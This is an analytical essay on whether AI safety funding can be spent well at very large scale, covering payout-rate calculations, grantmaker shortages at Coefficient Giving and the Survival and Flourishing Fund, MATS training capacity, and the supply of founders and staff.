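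Part of Chuzeville's model is already out of date. It starts from $0.22 billion of funding in 2025, less than half of Manifund's figure, and funders expect to give more in 2026 than the field could use in 2028 under the model. But its growth assumption is ordinary, with the field's capacity growing by a factor of about 1.5 each year between 2028 and 2035. At that rate, starting from $1.6 billion in 2026, capacity would pass $6.84 billion in 2030, three years earlier than in Chuzeville's model. This assumes the field is using the 2026 money well, which nobody can know yet.

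### Where the $7 billion estimate comes from

The person who made the $1.6 billion estimate also claimed that funding AI safety nonprofits until superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would cost only about $7 billion in present value. That is the amount a donor would need to invest today to pay all the future bills. If the claim is right, most of a $100 billion pool would need another use, and the same person would spend much of the remainder on computing power for safety work.

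The calculation starts from spending of $1.5 billion a year that grows 1.6 times a year, and from investments that double every year. For each dollar of spending today, a bill of $1.60 falls due in a year. A donor can cover it by investing 80 cents now, since the 80 cents will have doubled. Two years out, the bill is $2.56 and 64 cents will cover it. The bills keep growing, but the amount needed today for each one shrinks by a fifth every year, so even an endless series of them has a finite cost:

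$1.5 billion ÷ ln(2 ÷ 1.6) = $1.5 billion ÷ 0.223 = $6.7 billion

The post adjusts this down because superintelligence will not take forever to arrive and up because spending may grow faster than 1.6 times a year, settling on $7 billion. It calls the result unstable because 1.6 is close to 2, and the table shows how much the result varies.

| Yearly growth of investments | Cost of 5 years | Cost of 10 years | Cost with no end date |
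|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $4.5 billion | $6.0 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 1.7 times | $6.5 billion | $11 billion | $25 billion |
| 1.6 times | $7.5 billion | $15 billion | No limit |
| 1.1 times (10% a year) | $22 billion | $166 billion | No limit |

If investments grow no faster than spending, each year of spending requires setting aside at least as much money today as the year before it, so the total grows without limit as years are added. With a return of 10% a year, which most investors would consider good, five years of spending would cost about $22 billion today, and ten years would cost more than the whole $100 billion.

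The author argues for doubling on the grounds that AI companies will come to own a large share of the world's wealth and that two AI-focused hedge funds had recently grown about fivefold a year. Readers objected that one of the funds had grown far less than that, and that borrowing to raise returns also raises the chance of losing everything. They also doubted that anyone could invest hundreds of billions at such rates. This last objection seems hard to answer, because doubling every year would turn $100 billion into $3.2 trillion in five years.

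The growth of spending is just as uncertain. If spending kept growing at its 2026 pace of 2.8 times a year, even investments that doubled every year would fall behind. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) expects philanthropic funding to grow faster than AI investments, partly because later donors already hold such investments and will bring the high returns to the field.

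The $7 billion is the cost of staying on one projected path, not a measure of how much the field could use. The same author thinks the field is spending too little now and that further grants would still do a great deal of good. If so, spending should grow faster than the path projects.

### Short timelines

An annual payout rate of 1.2% avoids an absorption problem by leaving nearly all the money unspent. After five years, donors would have given $6 billion of their $100 billion. If transformative AI had arrived by then, none of the other $94 billion would have been used to prepare for it.

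The required speed therefore depends on how long the donors think they have. Suppose they want to spend the full $100 billion by a deadline, on top of the $1.6 billion a year from existing funders, with steady growth and no investment returns. With ten years, total spending would have to grow about 35% a year, which is slower than the field is used to. With five years, it would have to roughly double every year and reach $57 billion in the last one, an annual budget that is hard to imagine for a field of perhaps a few thousand people. With three years, it would have to multiply by about 3.6 every year.

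Few donors would try to spend everything, and people disagree about how much to hold back. The philosopher Will MacAskill has argued that large donors should invest now and give most of their money during the intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems do AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. In a draft he shared with Carol N and others, he estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N's estimate is 30–50%.

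For a $100 billion pool, MacAskill's figure implies spending $5 billion over three years, while Carol N's range implies $30–50 billion. To reach MacAskill's figure, spending would need to multiply by about 1.4 each year from 2026, which the field could manage without changing much. Carol N's range would require spending to multiply by 2.4 to 2.9 each year, so the field would have to repeat the exceptional growth of 2026 three times.

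Spending quickly is also risky. If transformative AI turns out to be twenty years away, donors who hurried will have paid for many weak projects, though they'll also have built organisations that last. Coefficient Giving handles this uncertainty by having one team plan for transformative AI within the next few years while its other AI teams diversify across timelines.

### Can the growth of 2026 continue?

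Much of the growth came from a decision by Coefficient Giving, which accounts for nearly 60% of the increase between 2025 and 2026, excluding the OpenAI Foundation. Its main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's rising prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. A funder that has been giving slowly can triple its giving once by deciding to speed up. Continued growth at the 2026 rate would bring spending to about $4.5 billion in 2027 and more than $12 billion in 2028, so that growth can't last long without new donors.

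The evidence from smaller funders is mixed. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, planned to mobilise about $100 million in 2026 and aims to grant $100 million in 2027. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year until 2024, dropped to $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Another foundation announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign of the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended more than the $14–28 million it had expected to in its main round.

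Overall growth could speed up simply because the mix of spending changes. The source of the $1.6 billion estimate suggests that technical work has been growing faster than the rest of the field. If so, its share of the total will rise each year and pull the overall growth rate up towards its own. Technical organisations may also want much more computing power as AI systems become more useful for research.

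So far, Coefficient Giving has grown largely by making bigger grants. Its public database lists 232 AI-related grants for 2025, averaging about $1.8 million, and 88 for 2026 by the autumn, averaging about $3.3 million. The 2026 average excludes Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Larger grants move money quickly as long as strong organisations are ready to expand. Even at an average of $10 million per grant, spending $6.6 billion a year would require 660 grants, nearly three times the 2025 count.

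## Are there enough grantmakers to spend the money well?

Someone has to investigate each of those 660 grants, argue for it to whoever controls the money, and keep in touch with the organisation afterwards. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, divides this work into judging proposals, renewing and enlarging past grants, and creating new organisations.

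A grantmaker investigates a proposal's plan, team and budget, then writes a recommendation for a senior colleague. She can also change the proposal, for example by recommending more money for one part and less for another, or by making the second half of the grant depend on results. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), by Jake Mendel of the funder's technical AI safety team, describes such a case. A researcher, Jason Gross, asked for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to plan something bigger and eventually gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They founded Theorem, a start-up that works on proving mathematically that software does what it should. Both say they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant.

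Renewals can be very quick because the funder already knows the organisation. Some grants take longer because the grantmaker helps with strategy or important hires. One Coefficient Giving grantmaker worked closely with Heron AI Security on a shortlist of urgent information security problems, which Heron's new programmes now address.

Active grantmaking takes the most staff time per dollar. There is no applicant, so the grantmaker has to plan the missing organisation, find a founder and help that person get started, and some searches will fail. Muehlhauser's examples of missing projects include a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. His team closed a call for proposals to make time for active grantmaking.

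Suppose a grantmaker works 1,600 hours a year and has about 1,070 left for grants after spending a third of her time on hiring, advice and other duties. If a $5 million renewal takes 40 hours, she can complete 26 a year and grant $130 million. If starting an organisation takes 400 hours and its first grant is $3 million, she can start two or three a year and grant about $8 million. The hours are invented, but a difference like this would help explain why Coefficient Giving's figures for one grantmaker range from $10 million a year to over $100 million. New organisations that do well will need renewals, so starting them also creates places for later money to go.

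### The case for a shortage

In March 2026, Julian Hazell, who moved from Coefficient Giving to the Astralis Foundation that year, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar roles would raise it to perhaps 70 to 90.

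If 30 to 60 grantmakers handled the about $570 million given in 2025, each would have handled roughly $10 million to $19 million. At $1.6 billion in 2026, the same number would handle $27 million to $53 million each. Hazell said he had regularly seen Coefficient Giving reject or delay proposals that plausibly cleared its bar, because it had too few people to evaluate them.

The most direct evidence comes from the funder's technical AI safety team. It made $40 million of grants in 2024 and, when Mendel wrote his post in late 2025, was on course for over $140 million that year. The final figure was over $150 million, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises a fellowship on the team. Headcount had tripled while grants had roughly tripled, and the team thought the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same.

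Impact per dollar held steady as the team spent more, which suggests that good projects had been going unfunded for lack of staff. If the team had already found all the best projects in 2024, the extra money should have gone to weaker ones and impact per dollar should have fallen. The team had only three grant investigators by late 2025, so each accounted for about $47 million.

Muehlhauser made a similar claim about future hires in May 2026. He expected a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million, that would otherwise usually sit in an account. When a strong candidate declines an offer, the funder often hires nobody instead. When Mendel received his offer, he learned that no other candidate was left.

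Staff numbers have also grown more slowly than money. Hazell's quick comparison of archived staff lists suggests that Coefficient Giving's programme staff for global catastrophic risks, which include AI and pandemics, grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or 26% to 36% a year. By comparison, AI safety giving nearly tripled in 2026.

### How far the evidence goes

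All of these staffing figures come from current or former employees of one funder, and most appeared in posts meant to attract applicants. They could still be right, since Coefficient Giving knows better than anyone how many proposals are waiting and has little reason to hire people it doesn't need. But the claim about impact per dollar is the team's judgement of its own grants, made before many of the 2025 projects could have produced much. Outsiders can infer from it that the team was about as enthusiastic about its new grants as about its old ones.

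Coefficient Giving also brought in an almost entirely new leadership team in 2025 and raised its giving across all causes by more than half. It had already concluded that it was spending too slowly on technical safety. A funder that decides to spend more will hire more people and make more grants, so staffing and grantmaking would rise together even if the existing staff could have granted much of the extra money.

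One of Mendel's colleagues thinks that without him, the team would have made fewer and less useful grants for theory and for interpretability, which studies how AI systems work internally. Mendel knew these areas better, so he improved the call for proposals and could evaluate applications faster. This is good evidence that an expert can help a funder move into an area it has neglected. It also implies that the team would have made some of those grants anyway, so the amount a grantmaker handles is more than what would go unspent without her.

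Growth in 2026 suggests that the amount of money granted per staff member isn't fixed. Coefficient Giving committed slightly more to technical safety, security and field-building in August 2026 than in all of 2025, after it shortened its investigations and began making larger grants. It was also hiring, but its staff probably didn't grow nearly as fast. The funder says staff time is still its main constraint, which can be true even if each person now moves much more money than before.

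Marcus Abramovitch also questioned the grantmaker shortage in a comment under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He divided about 1,400 people working on AI safety by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker. If an average organisation employs ten people, each grantmaker would handle about three organisations, which doesn't sound like much. The ratio would be nearer 22 if the count excluded the fifth of the field that works for leading AI companies or governments.

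A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that Abramovitch should count the people who could work on AI safety if they had funding, because much grantmaking aims to bring new people in. This is a fair objection to measuring the need by today's workforce. Abramovitch was unconvinced, since plenty of money and few strong projects could equally mean that some grantmakers should run projects themselves. His ratio suggests that keeping up with existing organisations can't explain most of any shortage of grantmakers, though it doesn't disprove one.

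### Five organisations and $10 million each

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was the commenter who couldn't see why millions should sit idle for lack of a grantmaker. On 17 May 2026, four days after Muehlhauser's post appeared, he offered a quick proof of concept by naming five organisations that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use by Coefficient Giving's own standards: the research groups Palisade, Apollo and METR, the training programme MATS, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

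Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which takes on temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him. They spend a month or two looking at organisations and then direct millions of dollars to them, largely on the common-sense view that a group seems good and underfunded. He argued that either this works and is easy, in which case Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, or it is hard, in which case the fund may be doing harm and should stop.

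Muehlhauser replied the next day that such groups may want a wider range of donors, because money from outside Coefficient Giving is scarcer. Others may have gained room for more funding since their last review, because his team can't recheck every grantee every few months. Some may be waiting in the queue, or may only have further uses for money that fall below the funder's bar. An organisation might also have just won a large grant that Alexander hadn't heard about. Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

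Muehlhauser said he didn't know many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest grantees. Many others were groups that Coefficient Giving was happy to fund generously. In some cases he had specific information that made him more pessimistic, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same decision. He expected his team to spend most of the time gained from new hires on strategy and active grantmaking, whereas the fund, as far as he knew, almost always responded to applications.

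That fund's method, the S-Process, saves evaluators a lot of time. To be sure of consideration, an applicant must win an early grant from a "speculator", a trusted person whom either Jaan Tallinn (the funder) or an adviser has chosen. Evaluators, called recommenders, then draw a curve for each application showing how much good they expect each further dollar to do (a marginal utility function). They discuss the applications and revise their curves. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, based on how far he wants to defer to each. Software uses both sets of curves to calculate the grants, which Tallinn can then adjust.

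In a simplified case, a recommender has $500,000 to allocate. She rates the first $300,000 for group A at nine points per dollar and anything beyond that at three. She rates the first $400,000 for group B at six points per dollar. Her money goes to A until it has $300,000, and the remaining $200,000 goes to B.

An organisation doesn't need broad agreement to get money this way. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the three recommenders on a track concerned with freedom accounted for all but $46,000 of it.

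Twelve recommenders produced $34.3 million of recommendations that year. If each worked full-time for the month or two that Alexander describes, together they worked one to two full-time years, so they recommended $17 million to $34 million per full-time year. That is close to Muehlhauser's lower figure for a new hire. The calculation leaves out the work of speculators and administrators. A round takes six to eight months, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 guidance for applicants, so the method does more to save evaluators' time than to shorten applicants' wait.

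But the fund's grants have been much smaller than Alexander had in mind. In 2025 it recommended $1.13 million for Palisade, $783,000 for Tarbell, $548,000 for METR and $289,000 for MATS. These total about $2.8 million, or 7% of the $40 million he thought the four could use. Most of the money for Palisade and METR also depended on other donors giving first. A recommender may be able to tell within a few weeks that a group deserves another $500,000, but deciding whether it should grow by $10 million requires knowing much more about its managers and plans.

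This weakens Alexander's choice between "easy" and "hard", because the difficulty depends on the size of the grant, but it doesn't answer his first point. Five plausible places for $50 million are good evidence that funders could give away some money without new organisations or long searches, though "does some good" is a lower bar than Coefficient Giving's.

Muehlhauser shows that needs can go unmet even when a careful funder has plenty of money. Only two of his reasons suggest a shortage of grantmakers, namely that nobody has time to do some reviews and that nobody has time to check some new needs. More staff would do little for an organisation that wants other donors, and would help a project below the funding bar only if a grantmaker improved it. He didn't say how common each reason was. A commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason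 applied to each applicant, which would take little effort and help the smaller fund direct its money better.

Alexander's own grant programme has run into the same constraint. It funded 42 of 654 applications, according to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). The programme turned down some good ideas because of limited money or conflicts of interest, and others because the evaluators couldn't examine them in enough depth to feel comfortable.

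### How much experience does the job need?

Alexander recalled Hazell telling him that funders needed relatively senior grantmakers, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. He wrote that if this was true, job advertisements should say so, or thousands of clever people would apply for nothing.

Muehlhauser didn't fully agree. He said specialist and senior posts may require several years' experience, but he had hired four generalists during or soon after their studies, and all of them moved a great deal of money within 18 months. Hazell then clarified that he didn't think grantmakers had to be senior. He said experienced people were harder to find, partly because somebody has to manage the younger ones, and that being bright was not enough. A later commenter claimed that Muehlhauser's four hires had all attended Harvard or Oxford.

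In its 2026 hiring notice, Coefficient Giving sought at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists, and it extended the deadline because it had too few applications. It eventually received over 1,500, according to a rejection email that an applicant later shared under Muehlhauser's post. The email said that successful candidates had stood out for their previous involvement in the field, their project proposals and their reasoning in a short assignment.

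Several commenters asked why the funder didn't hire the next-best candidates. Muehlhauser replied that managers' time is scarce too, and that a short hiring process reveals only a limited amount about a candidate. Mendel expected his team to lower its hiring bar slightly, but feared diffuse long-term harm if the bar dropped much further, and acknowledged that the team might be making the wrong trade-off. Hazell thinks Coefficient Giving has probably hired too slowly in the past. He also points out that a manager can review a researcher's paper before it goes out, whereas a busy manager may struggle to check a grantmaker's judgement quickly.

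These explanations are hard to reconcile with Muehlhauser's $30 million figure. If a good hire frees that much for excellent projects, someone half as productive would still free $15 million and should be well worth a manager's time. Coefficient Giving may be too cautious about hiring, or a weak grantmaker may do real damage by funding harmful projects and taking up colleagues' attention. The next-best candidate may also free much less than $15 million, because most of the money she handled would have been granted without her. Outsiders can't tell which of these matters most, but the dispute makes it hard to treat 1,500 applications as proof that there is no shortage.

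### Grantmakers per billion

At Muehlhauser's figures of $30 million to $100 million per person, each extra billion dollars a year requires 10 to 33 grantmakers. The table applies this to a $100 billion pool at the three earlier payout rates. It also includes a cautious case of $10 million per person, because Coefficient Giving's hiring notice reported an average of "$10M+" a year.

| Payout rate | New money a year | Grantmakers at $100 million each | At $30 million each | At $10 million each |
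|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | $1.2 billion | 12 | 40 | 120 |
| 5% | $5 billion | 50 | 167 | 500 |
| 20% | $20 billion | 200 | 667 | 2,000 |

The $10 million average looks too low for 2026. Coefficient Giving expected to make around $1 billion in AI and biosecurity grants that year. At $10 million per grantmaker, that would take 100 grantmakers, more than Hazell counts in the whole AI safety field. The $30 million figure is near the bottom of the range his count implies for the field in 2026.

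Granting an extra $5 billion a year would therefore take about 50 to 170 more grantmakers, on top of perhaps 45 now. If the profession grew by 36% a year, the upper end of Coefficient Giving's recent range, adding 50 people would take about two and a half years and adding 170 would take about five. Large gifts could begin in 2027, so adding 50 is manageable if hiring starts early, but if 170 are needed, some of the money would go unspent at first. An extra $20 billion a year would require at least 200 new grantmakers, several times the current number.

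These figures imply a plausible workload. At Coefficient Giving's 2026 average of $3.3 million per AI grant, moving $30 million means making about nine grants a year, and moving $100 million means making about 30. Making 30 grants would be hard if many required finding a founder, but much easier if they were renewals. Larger grants would also make it much easier, since moving $100 million would take only ten grants of $10 million.

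The mix will probably shift towards the slow work as the money grows, because there is a limit to how fast existing organisations can expand. A grantmaker who granted $100 million in 2026 by enlarging well-known groups might grant much less in 2029 if those groups could not absorb more. The lower staffing figures seem reasonable for the first billion or two dollars, but at $20 billion a year, grantmaking will probably need more people per dollar unless new organisations start very large.

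### Moving more money with the same people

Larger grants are the simplest way to reduce the number of grantmakers needed. Coefficient Giving made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026, and 31 grants the size of its $160 million grant to Resolution would use up about $5 billion. The essay *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* favours larger grants because transformative AI may come soon. It calls for funders to allocate between $1 billion and $50 billion a year within two to three years, much of it for safety work done by AI systems. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post noted that legal and administrative costs also depend more on the number of grants than on their size.

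Larger grants make each mistake more expensive. A funder who gives $10 million each to 16 groups can see which ones do well before giving any of them more, but a single $160 million grant relies heavily on one judgement about one team. Paying in stages reduces the risk but requires more reviews. There also have to be 31 organisations that can each use a grant that large.

General support, which an organisation can spend as it sees fit, also saves grantmakers time, because they judge the team and its overall direction and leave the choice of projects to the organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives almost all its grants this way. Longer grants save time too. Epoch AI's three-year renewal, for example, replaces what could have been three annual ones. But each renewal lets a funder question a plan, suggest something more ambitious or stop funding. A funder who has paid for three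 years in advance has less influence if the organisation's work becomes outdated in the first year.

Funders can also spend less time on each investigation. A commenter named Buhl asked why Coefficient Giving should hire more people before relaxing its standards of rigour, and Hazell replied in June 2026 that AI safety funders already seemed to be relaxing their standards. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator.

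Whether this is wise depends largely on how harmful the bad grants are. Suppose the grantmaker with 1,070 hours a year receives proposals of equal size, 70% of them good. If she spends 80 hours on each, she reviews 13, funds about nine good ones and rejects all the bad ones. If she spends 20 hours on each, she reviews 53 and funds about 37 good ones, but she misses half of the bad ones and funds eight of those too. If bad projects merely waste money, and money is plentiful, the quick method is far better. It is worse only if an average bad grant does more than about three and a half times as much harm as a good one does good.

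Some grants in this field could plausibly cross that threshold, for instance by helping an AI company advance faster. One commenter said Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI looks terrible in hindsight. It makes sense to save careful investigation for projects that could do serious damage and to approve a reliable group's extra computing budget quickly.

Temporary evaluators could take on part of this routine work, and other grant-giving fields commonly use outside reviewers. Training schemes and new funding platforms may eventually add more people. None of this replaces the long search for someone to start an organisation the field lacks, which Muehlhauser wants his new staff to work on for much of their time.

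Aaron Scher, another commenter, saw this as the key question. He thought Coefficient Giving has lots of money but too few obviously strong applicants, so extra grantmakers are valuable mainly if active grantmaking works. He had seen no evidence that would justify confidence that it does. Buhl was also doubtful, having found while working with a start-up incubator that founding one organisation yourself usually achieves more than persuading others to found two.

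Muehlhauser reports strong success so far, often with founders from outside his colleagues' immediate networks, and argues that spending more time searching turns up more founders. A grantmaker's encouragement helped lead to the creation of Theorem, although Gross had approached Mendel first. Readers can't infer much about how often such efforts fail from a few successes picked by the funder. Coefficient Giving could settle much of the argument by publishing how many founder searches it has begun, how many staff hours each took, and how many led to an organisation it would fund again.

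## Can organisations, founders and staff scale with the money?

Grantmakers can move money only as fast as organisations can use it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, told donors in its *Progress Report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. That total of about $15 million may include money METR already expected, so its room for more funding could have been smaller.

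METR had filled a range of posts by June 2026, which it credited to its candidates and donors. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the recruits included researchers from top PhD programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and a nonprofit founder, though reports to donors seldom discuss posts that stayed empty. In autumn 2025, METR had also hired Tom Cunningham, a senior economist who had last worked at OpenAI. Nonprofits can therefore sometimes hire experienced people from AI companies, but one hire is little evidence of how often they lose them.

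Two other established groups have secured more. Coefficient Giving's recent recommendations work out at about $35 million a year for Redwood Research and $23 million a year for Epoch AI. With METR's $15 million, the total is about $73 million a year. Donors who paid out only 1.2% of a $100 billion pool each year would have to find uses for sixteen times that amount.

### From 50 staff to 200

Suppose donors offer to pay for an AI safety organisation to grow from 50 staff to 200 in two years. It wants one manager for every seven other employees and, by the end, three directors above the managers. It expects 12% of its staff to leave each year. These figures and the ones below are assumptions.

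| Role | Today | After two years | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 38 | 140 | 102 |
| Managers and directors | 6 | 28 | 22 |
| Finance, legal, IT and other operations | 5 | 24 | 19 |
| Recruiters | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 50 | 200 | 150 |

The organisation has to double its staff each year. About nine people will leave in the first year, so it needs to hire 59 to grow from 50 to 100. In the second year it needs to hire 117. If a recruiter can fill 15 posts a year, it will need four recruiters in the first year and eight in the second.

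Hiring also takes up researchers' time. This estimate assumes that each hire takes 60 hours of reading applications, marking test tasks and interviewing, including time spent on unsuccessful candidates, plus 100 hours of training. At 1,600 working hours a year per person, hiring would take the equivalent of six full-time staff out of the original 50 in the first year and 12 out of 100 in the second, or 12% of existing staff time in both years.

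Managers are probably the hardest to find. If ten of the 38 researchers are willing and able to manage, the organisation can promote them, but it then has to replace ten of its most experienced researchers and still find 12 managers elsewhere. If it hires researchers first, its six managers will be responsible for 94 people by the end of the first year, or nearly 16 each. Hiring managers and operations staff early makes more sense, even though research output per dollar will fall for a while.

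At $300,000 per person, including benefits and office space but not computing, the organisation costs $15 million a year today. During the expansion it spends about $22 million in the first year and $43 million in the second, plus $4 million on recruitment, and ends with running costs of $60 million a year. If the donors promised only two years of support, it would then have no money to pay a payroll four times its old size. A sensible director would want a commitment for the third year before hiring most of these people.

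Competition from AI companies could raise staff costs. A 30% pay rise for all 200 staff would cost another $18 million a year without adding any researchers. It might still be a good use of money if it kept senior staff from leaving, since new staff depend on them.

This organisation's expansion would absorb an extra $45 million a year. An extra $5 billion would take about 111 such expansions, with nearly 17,000 new staff, including about 2,400 managers. The whole field employs perhaps 1,400 people. The example probably overstates the number of people needed, because the field appears to spend over $1.1 million per person, partly on computing. At that rate, $5 billion would require about 4,500 more people, which would take a little over four years if the field kept growing by 40% a year.

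### Are people or paid posts scarcer?

The best evidence on the supply of staff comes from MATS, which pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors. About 2,200 people applied for the 120 places planned in its summer 2026 cohort, or roughly 18 per place (MATS, 2026). Of those applicants, 569 said they had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

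Interest seems to have risen quickly. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* lists 845 men, women and non-binary applicants two cohorts before the summer cohort, and 700 one cohort before it. Applications then roughly tripled for the summer cohort. Part of that increase may be because MATS reviewed all applications centrally for the first time that summer, whereas each research group had previously reviewed its own.

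Like Coefficient Giving's 1,500 applicants, these numbers don't prove that the field has plenty of suitable people. But if one in ten of the people MATS turned away could do useful work after a year of good supervision, that would be about 208 people, more than MATS trains in a summer.

MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It earlier reported 80% for alumni who graduated before 2025. If paid jobs were very scarce, more of these people would presumably have left the field. However, the figures include people working for AI companies, and may include recent fellows whom MATS still supports, since MATS says about three quarters continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

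These numbers suggest that beginners are short of training places and entry-level posts, while organisations are short of people who are already trained. MATS, which exists to train researchers, describes the problem as a shortage of talent, but a repeatedly rejected applicant could reasonably describe it as a shortage of jobs. More money could ease both shortages by paying experienced researchers to supervise beginners and paying beginners while they learn.

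The supply of mentors limits how quickly this can happen. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows, the largest cohort MATS had run. Many mentors have research jobs at places such as Anthropic and Redwood Research. At the same ratio, ten times as many fellows would need 1,000 mentors, which is most of the people now in the field. Each mentor could take on more fellows, but would then have less time for each fellow and for their own research.

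MATS has been growing anyway, and in 2026 it added an autumn cohort, making three a year. It has also increased its support for each fellow, from a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing in summer 2026 to $19,200 and $24,000 for winter 2027, a 60% rise in total. Part of a larger training budget therefore goes to supporting each fellow better, which may be worthwhile but doesn't directly add anyone to the workforce.

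If each of MATS's three yearly cohorts had 120 fellows and 75% of them stayed in the field, the programme would supply 270 people a year. That would equal almost a fifth of the current workforce, but only 6% of the 4,500 people that an extra $5 billion a year might require. The rest would have to come from other programmes, universities and experienced people in other industries, including the managers, since a three-month fellowship can't produce them.

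### Who will start the new organisations?

Muehlhauser's team at Coefficient Giving thinks dozens of projects still need someone to start them. Besides the company scorecard and the specialised auditors, he wants projects that build and promote better monitoring of AI models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. He also wants technology for checking that parties to an agreement about AI comply with it.

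These projects need different kinds of founders. Someone running a company scorecard needs a reputation for fairness and must be willing to annoy powerful firms. Someone building verification technology may need to understand both computer hardware and international negotiations. Even if the world has thousands of capable founders, only a few may suit a particular project and want to run it.

MATS alumni give some idea of how often AI safety researchers start organisations. They have founded more than 30 initiatives, and about 10% of alumni have co-founded an AI safety start-up that is still active. These start-ups include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Theorem, the software verification company that Coefficient Giving helped to start.

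MATS alumni founded thirty initiatives in roughly four years, or about eight a year. If new organisations eventually spent $10 million a year each, the field would need 500 of them to use an extra $5 billion a year, and MATS alumni would take about 60 years to found that many. A small number of very large organisations, such as Resolution with its $160 million grant, could reduce the number needed, but few founders have the experience to justify starting at that scale. Most begin with a handful of people and find out what works before they expand, so a second million dollars in the first year may achieve little.

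MATS has responded by adding a track for founders and field-builders, which first ran in autumn 2026. It will take time to find out whether the track produces more organisations or mainly helps people who would have founded one anyway.

The shortage of founders may also be partly due to the current lack of money. Few people will leave a secure job to start an organisation while its funding is only rumoured, so more may come forward once the new donors begin making grants. That seems plausible for founders who want donors other than Coefficient Giving. It is less convincing as an explanation of Muehlhauser's vacancies, because his team already has money for the right founder and still hasn't received good applications for many of these projects. However, his team has particular projects in mind, and people capable of founding an organisation often prefer their own ideas.

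### Five thousand institutes

Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, argued that the new donors will find too few organisations and projects they want to fund, and worried that they would then leave the money unspent. She thought that American charities overall, which already receive about $600 billion a year, could probably take another $50 billion without much trouble.

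She compared $50 billion a year with the budgets of organisations that people in her circles respect. It would pay for six Gates Foundations, 67 Coefficient Givings, 333 Arc Institutes (a biomedical research centre with a budget of about $150 million) or 5,000 Institutes for Progress (a Washington think tank that spends about $10 million a year). She concluded that the world has orders of magnitude fewer great organisations than it would need, and called for new institutions and many more talented people to run them.

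The think tank is a better comparison than the Gates Foundation or Coefficient Giving because its own staff do the work. The other two pass most of their money on to other organisations, so 67 more funders the size of Coefficient Giving would still need organisations to fund. Ransohoff's figure covers every cause. For AI safety alone, an extra $1.2 billion a year would pay for 120 organisations the size of the think tank, which would still be a great many for such a small field.

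*The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace*, a reply on the EA Forum, accepts that philanthropy needs more people to allocate money and build organisations, but rejects Ransohoff's claim that the dollars won't get spent without enough compelling initiatives. If the reply is right, money going to weak projects is a bigger danger than money sitting idle. Donors who have taken a tax deduction, made a public pledge and have many fundraisers approaching them may well lower their standards.

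Others in philanthropy agree with Ransohoff that spending will be difficult. In *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, written for the Mulago Foundation, Hughes-Smith (2026) discusses the "absorption problem". Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches funders with scientific projects, called deploying philanthropic capital "hard" in WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

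### A prize for a plan

Shortly before Ransohoff's essay appeared, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel complained in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* that nobody seemed to know how to turn hundreds of billions of dollars into a better outcome from AI. He offered $20,000 in prizes for answers of up to 1,000 words to one of four questions, including what entrants would do, and when, if they ran the OpenAI Foundation. He wanted them to explain how the money would achieve something, not just name an important cause.

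Patel received over 600 essays across the four questions, according to *Blog prize winners*. The second and third prizes went to essays on economic policy and on how AI companies might make money. The winner, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, answered the question about the Foundation and proposed spending $40–60 billion over ten years to stop diseases from spreading through the air.

Her plan relies heavily on far-UVC lamps, which emit ultraviolet light at wavelengths she describes as safe for people and deadly to microbes. The Foundation would spend $5 billion on safety studies and trials, then commit $15 billion to buying lamps so that manufacturers would invest in producing them. Another $15–25 billion would pay to install them in hospitals, schools, airports and workplaces. The last $3–5 billion would go towards building political support for governments to eventually take over.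 These stages add up to $38–50 billion, somewhat less than her upper total.

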